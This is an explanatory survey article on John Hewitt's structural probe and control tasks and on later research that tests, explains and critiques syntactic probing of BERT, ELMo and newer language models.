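# The influence of John Hewitt's probing work on interpretability research

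## The structural probe and control tasks

John Hewitt is an assistant professor of computer science at Columbia University who studies the internal workings of language models. Hewitt earned a PhD at Stanford University in 2024 under Christopher Manning and Percy Liang. Each advisor co-wrote one of Hewitt's two 2019 papers on probing, a way to find out what a neural network has learned about language.

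Hewitt's paper with Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for a sentence's grammatical tree in the geometry of a model's word vectors. Doubts he had when he finished that paper led to his paper with Liang, which introduced control tasks to test whether a probe's success depends at all on the model under study.

### Representations and probes

A language model learns to predict words from the words around them. The model turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. A word's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. Older methods such as word2vec gave each word one fixed vector, but from about 2018 the leading models computed a different vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the sentence.

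Hewitt studied two of these models, ELMo and BERT. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) built ELMo from LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running state. One half of ELMo runs forward and predicts the next word, while the other runs backward and predicts the previous one. ELMo yields three vectors per word: one from the spelling alone (layer 0) and one from each of two layers that use context. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained BERT to restore words hidden at random, using the text on both sides. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Neither model was trained on grammatical analyses.

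The numbers in these vectors carry no labels, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to interpret them. They freeze the network, run sentences through it, and train the probe to predict some property of each word, such as its part of speech (noun, verb and so on), from the word's vector. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the vectors contain information about the property in a form the probe can use. This does not show that the network itself uses that information, which Belinkov (2021) describes as one of the method's main limitations in the survey *Probing Classifiers*.

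Probing predates Hewitt's work. Belinkov traces it to studies of fixed word vectors in 2015. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. In one network, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. A probing result therefore depends on the power of the probe as well as on the vectors, and much of the later debate over probing has been about how to separate the two.

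Alain and Bengio also noticed that layers with random, untrained weights already helped their probes. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the same in language tasks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, and credited an earlier study by Conneau and colleagues with using untrained networks as a baseline. Probes on an untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of probes on their best trained model at part-of-speech tagging. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network fell below every trained one. They suspected that, with enough examples, a probe could identify the neighbouring words from a vector and memorize which tags went with which combinations. A direct test supported this explanation, since probes identified neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. Probing papers came to report, alongside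 their main results, a random-representation baseline, which is the score a probe reaches on vectors from an untrained network.

### Looking for a tree in a vector space

A dependency tree shows a sentence's grammar by attaching every word except the root to the word it depends on. Hewitt's standard example is "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. In the tree, "chef" attaches directly to "was", six words later, while "store" is lower down, inside the clause "who ran to the store".

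Probes for individual labels cannot show whether a model encodes a whole syntax tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) recast this as a question about distances between word vectors. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. The distances for all pairs determine the tree, since joining the pairs at distance 1 reproduces it. So if the distances between a sentence's word vectors match its tree distances, the vectors encode the tree.

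The raw vectors are unlikely to match, because they have to encode much besides grammar. The structural probe therefore applies a linear transformation first: a matrix B that turns each vector h into a new vector Bh, stretching some directions and discarding others. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

which is the sum of the squared components of B(hᵢ − hⱼ). The entries of B are all that the probe learns. Training uses sentences that linguists have already parsed, and adjusts B to minimise

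Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

where s runs over the sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence and d_T is the tree distance. A sentence has |s|² pairs of words, so the division keeps long sentences from swamping short ones. The same B has to serve for every sentence, which makes the hypothesis one about the vector space as a whole.

In the phrase "the old dog", "the" and "old" both attach to "dog". If B maps "the" to the point (0,0), "dog" to (1,0) and "old" to (1,1), the squared distance is 1 from "the" to "dog", 1 from "dog" to "old", and 1 + 1 = 2 from "the" to "old". These are exactly the tree distances. To get a tree from the distances, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the lowest total distance. Here it keeps the two links of length 1 and drops the link of length 2, so "the" and "old" are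 each linked to "dog" and not to each other, even though they are adjacent in the phrase.

The ordinary distance from "the" to "old" is √2, about 1.4, but the squared distance is 2, because the two steps between them are at right angles and Pythagoras' theorem applies. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances fitted consistently better and left the reason to later research. Taking square roots afterwards would not change the tree, because it does not change which pairs are closer than others.

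Distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a separate depth probe, with its own matrix, so that the squared length of Bh approximates the number of edges between a word and the root. In the example, "dog" should have a depth of 0 and the other two words a depth of 1. The deeper word of a linked pair is the dependent.

### What the structural probe found

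The test sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* section of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed text. The main score is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of tree edges recovered, ignoring their direction and type. The table also gives the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, and how often the depth probe identified the correct root.

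| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Layer 0, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Layer 0 plus an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
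| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The chain links each word to the next, and it gets nearly half the edges right because so many English words attach to a neighbour. The most important comparison is between ELMo layer 1 and the untrained LSTM, which has the same capacity. Training adds 17 points. Hewitt and Manning found that the untrained network's trees were mostly the chain with a few simple departures from it. The low scores in the first three rows show that this probe cannot learn to parse from just any informative vector.

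Hewitt and Manning then limited the number of dimensions that B could keep. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the models' vectors have 768 or 1,024. The part of the space that encodes tree distance is therefore small, and it was about the same size in all three models. They noted this similarity but did not explain it.

BERT's score of 82.5 measures something narrower than its knowledge of grammar. Hewitt and Manning's reviewers had pointed out that a probe could predict each word's head, as an ordinary parser does, and the two conceded that a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse more accurately than theirs. But they were testing "an extremely strict notion where all pairs of words know their syntactic distance", with that information a global property of the vector space. A model could fail this test and still encode syntax in some other form.

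In the accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), Hewitt informally tested what the method captures by putting more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The trees recovered from BERT-large contained errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together. Hewitt presented this result, based on four sentences, as only suggestive and left a proper study to others, who have since put the structural probe through harder tests.

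### Control tasks

After the first paper, Hewitt worried about how the probe was trained. Training uses correct parse trees to find B, and in the Stanford thesis *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) asks, "how do we know we can't just find, well, anything?" A random-representation baseline answers this only in part, because it compares one set of vectors with another and does not measure how much of the task the probe can do on its own.

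As long as the vectors preserve the sentence, a probe with enough capacity and enough examples can learn any task that could be learned from the sentence directly. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019) compares this to training a neural network to name the objects in a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera had learned to recognise objects. Testing on new sentences does not remove the problem, because most of their words also occurred in the training set, and a probe that has memorized facts about particular words will still do well.

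Hewitt and Liang set out to measure this capacity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which received the runner-up award for best paper at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, that November. They give the probe a second task that the model cannot have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word type (the word "dog" as a dictionary item, as opposed to its separate occurrences) one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely. If "dog" is assigned "past-tense verb", every "dog" in the corpus gets that label, whatever the sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels from English text, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and using the label it learned for that word in its own training.

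The control task is informative because every occurrence of a word type gets the same label. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new label for each occurrence, nothing learned in training would carry over to new sentences, and every probe would score near chance. For grammar, they used dependency edge prediction, in which the probe picks the word that each word depends on. The control version randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

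Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a selective probe does well on the first and badly on the second. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which have one or more non-linear layers between the input vector and the prediction. For edge prediction, which involves pairs of words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one. All figures in the next table are for ELMo layer 1.

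| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, same MLP cut to 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Edge prediction, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edge prediction, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Edge prediction, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

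The linear probe and the large MLP differ by a tenth of a point in part-of-speech accuracy, but by more than 21 points in accuracy on random labels. On part-of-speech accuracy alone, the two probes would seem equivalent, or the MLP slightly better, even though memorization could have contributed much more to the MLP's score. The linear probe can also memorize, since it reached 71% accuracy on the random labels.

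The probes also made different errors. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang guessed that the MLP had picked up two separate signals, that the word has a plural ending and that it is part of a name, and combined them into its own distinction.

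For edge prediction, the case for simple probes is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's text suggests. The text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but their results table lists 6.6 for that probe and 16.7 for the version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training. A second table supports the lower figure, with 6.7 for the default setting. The bilinear probe was still more selective than the MLPs, but it was less accurate, and an MLP remained the most accurate probe even after Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity. They concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. A researcher who wants that information has to accept a probe that memorizes more. Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe itself.

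Researchers had mostly relied on dropout to keep their probes simple. For MLP probes on part-of-speech tagging, dropout slightly lowered selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked far better and barely reduced accuracy. Penalising large weights could also work, but only at certain settings. Training on fewer sentences helped with part-of-speech tagging but hurt edge prediction.

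### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which seems to show that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reproduced the gap, with accuracies of 97.2 on layer 1 and 96.6 on layer 2, but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4) than on layer 1 (26.0). They suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from layer 1 because that layer is closer to the input. Since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, the extra 0.6 points may come from recognising words rather than from a better encoding of grammar. Hewitt notes in the blog post that the figures reopen the question without confirming this explanation.

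An MLP probe for parts of speech scored 97.1 on vectors from an untrained LSTM and 97.0 on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo. Comparing accuracy alone with this random-representation baseline would suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Because probes on ELMo reached the same accuracy with less access to word identity, Hewitt and Liang inferred that they must have drawn on something ELMo had acquired in training. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the control score fairly measures how much the probe relies on word identity in the real task, and critics soon questioned what selectivity measures.

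Hewitt and Liang's own figures also show layer 1 as more selective than layer 2 in one syntactic case, although they describe layer 2 as more selective across all probes and both tasks. On edge prediction, the simpler bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, and an accuracy of 89.7 on layer 1 and 84.5 on layer 2.

Alain and Bengio had compared a probe to a thermometer. Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing it to a craftsperson instead, because its results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it is given. By the time of the thesis, Hewitt was less satisfied with subtracting control-task accuracy from a probe's accuracy, calling it "a bit of a kludge" that later work had corrected. Hewitt still held that a probe's simplicity is what guards against spurious findings.

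## Syntax in BERT and later language models

The structural probe appeared in 2019, early in BERTology, the research into what BERT and similar models encode and how. Other researchers later explained its geometry and trained it on new languages and models. Some also disputed what its scores mean.

### Why squared distance works

Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distances between vectors fit grammatical trees better than ordinary distances, but had not explained why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) explained in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that ordinary distance cannot reproduce any tree that branches.

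In a star-shaped tree where three words A, B and C all attach to one central word, each of the three is 1 edge from the centre and 2 edges from the other two. Ordinary distances between points cannot match these counts in any number of dimensions. A and B would have to lie on opposite sides of the centre to be 2 apart, and so would A and C. B and C would then occupy the same point, although they should also be 2 apart.

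Squared distance removes the conflict. If the centre is at (0,0,0), A at (1,0,0), B at (0,1,0) and C at (0,0,1), then A, B and C are each at squared distance 1 from the centre and 2 from each other. The same construction works for every tree. Each edge gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and each word is placed one unit along that direction from the word it depends on. Two words separated by m edges are then m perpendicular steps apart, so their squared distance is m by Pythagoras' theorem. This construction needs n − 1 dimensions for a sentence of n words.

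Coenen and colleagues also proved that no power below 2 works for all trees. In a star with k outer words, at least one pair of outer words is no more than √(2 + 2/(k − 1)) apart. This bound approaches √2 as k grows, and √2 raised to a power below 2 is less than 2, the tree distance between any two outer words. Powers above 2 can work, but they knew of no simple way to describe the resulting geometry.

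The directions do not have to be exactly perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a model could approximate the construction by adding a random step to the vector of each word's head, without laying out the whole tree in advance. The proof shows that this geometry is possible and simple, but not that BERT uses it. In BERT-large, the average squared length of an edge ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas the exact construction would make every squared length 1. Coenen and colleagues suggested that these systematic differences reflect something in BERT's syntax that dependency trees leave out.

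"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" (2019) used the training method from Hewitt's structural probe to study word meaning. It fitted a matrix that brings together occurrences of a word used in the same sense. The matrix improved the score on a word-sense test only slightly, from 71.1 to 71.5. It was close to orthogonal to the syntax matrix, which suggests that BERT keeps syntax and meaning in separate parts of its vector space.

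### Other languages and other grammars

In a follow-up study, *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) examined whether one model represents the grammar of different languages in the same way. They trained structural probes on a version of BERT that had been trained on text in 104 languages. They tested 11 of these, using treebanks annotated under Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme designed to be consistent across languages. For each language, they compared the probe with a left-to-right chain and with a copy of the model with randomised layers.

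| Languages used to train the probe | Average UUAS | Gain over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The test language | 76.8 | 22.0 |
| The best single other language | 68.5 | 13.7 |
| All ten other languages | 70.4 | 15.5 |
| All eleven languages | 74.1 | 19.2 |

A probe trained without parsed sentences in the test language kept about 70% of the gain. Transfer was weakest for Chinese, where the probe trained on the other ten languages beat the baseline by only 7.1 points. Some of the transfer may come from word fragments that languages share, and the experiment could not fully separate their effect from that of shared grammar.

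Chi and colleagues also took each pair of linked words, subtracted one transformed vector from the other, and plotted the differences. The probe's training fixes the length of these difference vectors at about 1 but does not constrain their direction. The differences still formed clusters that largely matched UD's relations, such as subject and object, and English and French examples of the same relation clustered together. The probe was not trained on the relations' names, so it could not have memorized them, which was the danger Hewitt and Liang had raised. Some clusters departed from UD, such as those that separated adjectives that precede their noun from those that follow it.

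The evidence for the clusters comes from plots that Chi and colleagues drew with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together but can distort the larger layout. A plot made with a simpler linear method showed no clear pattern. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) nevertheless suggests that these difference vectors may explain the squared distances, since a model that encodes each relation as a vector offset would produce the kind of steps Coenen and colleagues described.

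Annotation schemes differ in how they draw a sentence's tree. In "has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and attaches "room" directly to it, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes "has" the root and attaches "room" to "from". Hewitt and Manning considered such choices somewhat arbitrary and had hoped to avoid them by probing for the distances between words in the tree instead of which word governs which.

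In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) found that the probe's results depend on the annotation scheme. They trained it on Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) in 13 languages, for both multilingual BERT and ELMo. To get directed trees, they combined the distance and depth probes. They allowed edges only from a shallower word to a deeper one, and used an algorithm to choose the tree with the shortest edges. BERT's trees matched UD better than SUD by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. The gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but the trees for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish matched SUD better.

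Ordinary parsers trained on the two schemes scored almost the same, 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, so SUD is not simply harder to learn. But SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.9 edges compared with 4.2 for UD, and the preference for UD was stronger where the trees differed more in shape. Unlike a parser, the structural probe has to fit every distance in a tree. Part of the preference may therefore come from the probe rather than BERT, since flatter trees could be easier to fit.

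### A probe against a parser

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked why a syntactic probe needed a new design when computational linguists already had parsers. They built a parser with the same matrix and distance formula as the structural probe and changed only the training objective. The structural probe is trained to match the tree distance between every pair of words, while the parser is trained only to make the correct tree the shortest one that connects all the words. The parser can do this by placing linked words near each other and all other pairs far apart.

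Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared a parser with the structural probe on multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher correlation between predicted and true distances in all nine. The researchers then extracted a tree from each model's output and recomputed the distances by counting edges in that tree. The average difference in correlation fell to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommended UUAS as the better-understood measure, and concluded that the parser was the better tool for probing syntax.

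In their 2019 paper, Hewitt and Manning tested a strict geometric claim and acknowledged that other probes would parse better, so the parser's higher UUAS does not contradict the paper. Chi and colleagues, including Hewitt, agreed in 2020 that UUAS alone is not enough to evaluate the probe, because a model can score perfectly without representing any of the longer distances.

The criticism does apply when the probe is used more loosely, to measure how much syntax a model encodes. An equally small parser recovered more of the tree from the same vectors, so a low UUAS from the structural probe may reflect its training objective. One reviewer objected that the parser's objective has the tree built into it, so its results cannot show that the vectors already contained trees. Hall Maudslay and colleagues answered that the structural probe trains on the same trees, merely converted into distances.

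Another challenge concerned the probe's linearity. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This version has the same number of learned parameters, but its output levels off at 2 however far apart the vectors are. UUAS rose in all six languages tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. White and colleagues inferred that BERT encodes some syntax non-linearly, and pointed out that the formula resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word's vector draws on the others.

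However, the distance correlation fell in English, Finnish and Korean. A distance measure that cannot exceed 2 is good at separating a word's neighbours in the tree from other words, but poor at ranking the words farther away. Like the parser, the non-linear probe finds edges better but does not consistently describe the whole geometry better. Both studies also used the last layer of multilingual BERT, while Chi and colleagues had found trees easiest to recover from layer 7 or 8. White and colleagues' linear probe scored 58.0 in English, compared with 80.1 for Chi and colleagues' probe, although differences in data may explain some of the gap.

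### Grammatical nonsense

The test sentences in all these studies had ordinary meanings, which give clues to grammar. For example, a probe can predict how "dog", "chased" and "cat" connect in a sentence from what the words mean. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed many of these clues by replacing words in English test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical form, as in "I povicated your briticists very much", which left the correct trees unchanged. They trained the structural probe and the 2020 parser on normal sentences, then tested both on the nonsense sentences, using vectors from BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2, which predicts each word from the preceding ones.

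The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. For BERT, it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with word positions. The structural probe, scored on distance correlation, kept much less of its advantage over a baseline that ignores the words and always predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

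Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that researchers should not cite existing probes as evidence that BERT encodes syntax, but they did not conclude that BERT fails to encode it. The probes scored lower on nonsense sentences containing invented words, which shows that meaning contributed to their earlier scores, but the size of that contribution remains uncertain. The probes had learned from normal sentences and may have come to depend on clues that the nonsense sentences lacked. Training them on nonsense as well would have been fairer, but there were too few invented words to do so. BERT also had to produce vectors for words that were not in its training text.

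They also objected that too few trees are possible without labels or directions. A five-word sentence has only 125, and some are much more common than others, so a probe can do well by guessing typical shapes. With directions and UD's 36 relation types, the same sentence has more than one billion possible trees.

### Adding the type and direction of each relation

The structural probe's distances are the same for "the cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat". In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) kept the distances and added angles. Their polar probe is still a single matrix, but it is trained with a second objective on the difference vectors between linked words. This objective pushes two difference vectors to lie along the same line if their relations are of the same type, and at right angles otherwise.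 The line then gives the type of a relation, and the direction along it shows which word is the head.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how well the angle between two word pairs' difference vectors shows whether the pairs have the same syntactic relation. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the model's raw vectors 80%. On an untrained network, the polar probe scored 50%, which is chance. It recovered the tree without relation types or directions about as well as the structural probe did. It identified edges with the correct type and direction 70.2% of the time for BERT-large and about 61% to 63% for two newer and much larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. About 128 dimensions were enough, close to what Hewitt and Manning had found for distances alone. The study covered only English.

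The structural probe's score of 74%, below that of the raw vectors, is hard to reconcile with the clusters that Chi and colleagues had seen. However, the two results come from different models and different tests. A t-SNE plot can show a relation as one or several tight groups even when its examples do not share a direction across the whole space. The polar probe does find shared directions, but it is trained with relation labels, so its result is not independent evidence that a model sorts relations as linguists do.

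### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still train the structural probe, but use it to answer different questions. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traces the order in which BERT builds a syntax tree. The method trains a separate probe for each layer, on a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below it. It scores edges inside phrases, such as the subject, separately from edges that join the main verb to its direct dependents. For each group, it then calculates the average layer at which UUAS improves, giving more weight to layers with larger gains.

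On single-clause English sentences, both sizes of BERT built phrases before the framework of the clause, while GPT-2 built both at about the same depth. When BERT preferred a verb form that did not agree with the subject, the clause framework had tended to form too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. The evidence for this link is thin, because the two BERT models failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 sentence pairs. The study did not control for clues from meaning and recommends nonsense sentences for future work.

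In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) applied the 2019 training procedure, including the squared distance, to 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They changed the test, writing 1,000 sets of three questions, such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In each question, the second subject ("him" or "he") should be one edge from its verb. If the probe recovers only UD distances, it should predict the same distance in all three.

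In all 13 models and at most layers, the distance was longer with "expect" than in the "see" question, and shorter with "think". The differences were modest, about 0.1 to 0.3 against a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. The choice of main verb does not explain the differences, since "expect he ate" and "expect him to eat" differed in the same way.

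Chen and Chin's explanation draws on the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's later theory of grammar, in which a phase is a piece of structure that the grammar completes and then largely closes off. They propose that models place two words closer together when a completed phase contains both, as the clause "he ate" does. The boundary of a smaller phase also separates "he" from "ate", so the explanation works only if sharing a clause reduces the distance more than the boundary increases it. Phase theory does not cover distances in a model, and Chen and Chin present their explanation as one possibility.

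They also replaced a model's internal vector for the main verb with one from another type of question, without changing the words. In 8 of the 13 models, the probe distances shifted as the theory predicted in every comparison.

The "expect" result depends on where the training trees attach "him". Some grammatical analyses attach it to "expect" instead of "eat", which would lengthen the distance even if phases had no effect. Chen and Chin found the subject-verb distance constant across the three questions in 98.8% of their sets, but they used a parser that follows a different annotation scheme from the probe's training data. They argue that the two schemes agree on the edges that matter. If the schemes disagree on the edge to "him", the longer distance with "expect" could come from UD itself, and only the shorter distance with "think" would need another explanation.

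## Control tasks in research practice and teaching

Researchers still run control tasks seven years after Hewitt and Liang proposed them. But researchers soon disagreed about what selectivity scores measure, and some papers from 2026 use the term "control task" for procedures that test something else.

### The dispute over selectivity

Hewitt and Liang advised researchers to prefer probes that do badly on random labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) gave nearly the opposite advice in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommending the most accurate probe available, however complex. They defined the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing a word's vector reduces uncertainty about its label. This amount depends only on the vectors and the labels. A weak probe underestimates it by missing some of the information, so a stronger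 probe gives a closer estimate.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that, under this definition, a model's vectors cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself, because the model computes them from the sentence. To get a useful comparison, they introduced a control function, which replaces each vector with a degraded version, and measured how much information about the labels was lost. A control task instead keeps the vectors and changes the labels.

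In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring the effort needed to extract a property. Suppose one person has the labels and wants to send them to another, who has only the vectors. They can work in batches, training identical probes on the labels sent so far and using the predictions to compress the next batch. If the vectors make a property easy to extract, the probes predict well after a few batches and the message is short. Memorizing random labels takes many examples, so the message is longer even if the probe ends up accurate.

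Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' approach. They started from a standard breakdown of a probe's loss, the measure of error that its training minimises:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels, I(T; R) is the information the vectors carry about them, and KL is the gap between the probe's predictions and the best possible ones. The loss can be low because the vectors are informative or because the probe has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that Hewitt and Liang were right to distinguish these two causes.

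The same formula also supports Pimentel and colleagues. KL is never negative, so a better probe can lower the loss only to H(T) − I(T; R). On this account, a powerful probe cannot make the vectors seem more informative than they are. The two sides agree on the mathematics, but Pimentel and colleagues want to measure how much information the vectors contain, while the other side wants to measure how easily a simple probe can extract it.

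Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and the control-function criterion are equivalent, apart from irrelevant constants, when both use loss instead of accuracy. This holds only if the random labels are unrelated to the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's labels do not meet this condition, because a vector that identifies the word also determines its label.

To test the equivalence, Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 settings of a part-of-speech probe on multilingual BERT. The table gives the rank correlations between criteria, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

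| Language | Selectivity vs control function | Selectivity: accuracy vs loss | Control function: accuracy vs loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Every correlation in the table is weak, and even switching from accuracy to loss within one criterion produced a largely different ranking. Zhu and Rudzicz wrote that the criteria "highly agree" because the correlations in the first column are about as high as those in the other two. The criteria did support some of the same rules of thumb. Smaller probes usually did better on both, although the smallest were not always the best. Without a penalty on large weights, a probe with one hidden layer of 40 units did best.

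Hewitt's own revision came in *Conditional probing* (2021), written with Kawin Ethayarajh, Liang and Manning. It replaces the random labels with a direct test of what a representation adds to a baseline, such as the fixed vector that a word has in every sentence. The researchers train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together:

gain = loss with the baseline − loss with the baseline and the representation

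Both probes can already identify the word, so word identity cannot account for the gain. The gain measures only usable information, which is information that the chosen type of probe can extract. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a linear probe could not decode it. Conditional probing therefore keeps Hewitt and Liang's emphasis on simple probes while using the terms of information theory.

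The method is also relevant to Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity explained the higher part-of-speech accuracy of ELMo's first layer. When the 2021 study gave the probes fixed word vectors as a baseline, it found parts of speech accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested, as would be expected if Hewitt and Liang were right.

### Control tasks in 2026

Five works from 2026 illustrate how researchers now treat the check, but they are too few to show how common it is. They differ most in whether they give a recurring item the same random label each time it appears, as Hewitt and Liang's design requires.

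In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) kept this design for seven grammatical and semantic properties. They trained linear probes at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters), using intermediate versions released by the models' developers.

Selectivity was negative at every point in both models for two of the properties, the length of the link between a word and its head and the word's depth in the dependency tree. Wang and colleagues explain that both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word. The random control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify, so they were easier to predict than the real labels.

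Selectivity compares two tasks that may differ in difficulty, so zero is a poor threshold for properties that depend on context, and a negative value does not show that a model lacks the information. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the models were learning something relevant. Wang and colleagues advise caution about results for properties with negative selectivity.

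Wang and colleagues also used control tasks to correct a measurement other than accuracy. A trained probe defines a set of directions in the vector space, and they calculated how much of the gradient of the model's own training loss lies along those directions. The gradient shows which changes to a vector would most affect the model's next-word predictions. They compared this share with the share expected for random directions, did the same for the control probe, and subtracted the control probe's result from the real probe's. They call the difference Concept Energy, and it is positive when the loss is more sensitive to the real probe's directions than to the control probe's.

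The subtraction made the measure more stable. When they cut the training data for a part-of-speech probe to 1/64, the uncorrected measure's peak rose to about 3.1 times its original value, while Concept Energy's peak rose to about 1.06 times. These are medians across three layers of the smaller model.

Concept Energy usually peaked before selectivity rose fastest, for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. When raw probe scores were used instead of selectivity, the count was 10 for each model, so the control task made little difference to this conclusion.

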